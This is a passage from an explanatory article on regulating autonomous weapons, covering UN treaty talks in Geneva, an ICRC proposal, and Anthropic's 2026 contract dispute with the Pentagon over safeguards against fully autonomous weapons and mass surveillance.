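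Trump's memo keeps commanders accountable for the lawful use of AI. But a commander who launches an approved weapon in good faith, after proper training, may have committed no crime if it kills the wrong people. This can also happen with ordinary weapons, but it could become more common with autonomous ones because no one decided to attack those particular people.

### The United Nations talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. Decisions under the treaty require consensus, so a single country can block them. A group of government experts has worked on a draft that would prohibit autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the law of war and regulate the rest, for example by limiting their targets and their area and time of operation. The group was supposed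 to finish in time for the treaty's review conference in November 2026.

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* describes growing calls for regulation or a ban. In late 2025 more than 150 countries supported a UN General Assembly resolution on the subject, but the United States and Russia voted against it.

No treaty on autonomous weapons was in force in early December 2026. The November conference could not have changed that, because a new protocol to the convention takes effect six months after 20 countries have accepted it. Even then, it binds only the countries that accept it. Supporters frustrated by the need for consensus could negotiate a separate treaty outside the convention, as happened with the bans on landmines and cluster bombs. The United States, Russia and China never joined either of those treaties, and would probably stay out of one on autonomous weapons too.

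Rules like those in the draft would hardly affect hand-flown drones, or drones that only home in on a target their pilot has chosen. They would have much more effect on swarms that search for targets by themselves. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to go further and prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. That ban would rule out drones that hunt infantry but allow those that hunt tanks, subject to limits.

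### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

AI companies can also try to set limits through their contracts. In January 2026 the Pentagon adopted a policy requiring its suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon blacklisted the company as a supply-chain risk, according to The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands*. The Arms Control Association called the Pentagon's response in February and March "unprecedented coercive actions".

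Anthropic argued that current models are not reliable enough for weapons that choose targets without people. The Pentagon's position was that the government, not a supplier, should decide which lawful uses to allow. It has a fair point that troops should not depend on software that a company could switch off during an operation. But no American law specifically bans autonomous weapons, and the defense secretary can rewrite Directive 3000.09. A contract limited only by "any lawful use" would leave most decisions about using these weapons to the department that wants them.

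The dispute was ongoing in June, when Trump's memo strengthened the Pentagon's position. The White House told agencies to ensure that no company can, without the government's approval, disable or materially change an AI system that troops rely on. As far as the law allows, agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the new policy, though they can grant exceptions of up to a year.

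The outcome will probably have little effect on small attack drones, which use compact recognition software rather than large language models like Claude. It matters more for software that plans operations or assigns targets to a swarm. The Pentagon can turn to other suppliers for that software, though, so one company's refusal may delay such a system but is unlikely to prevent it.
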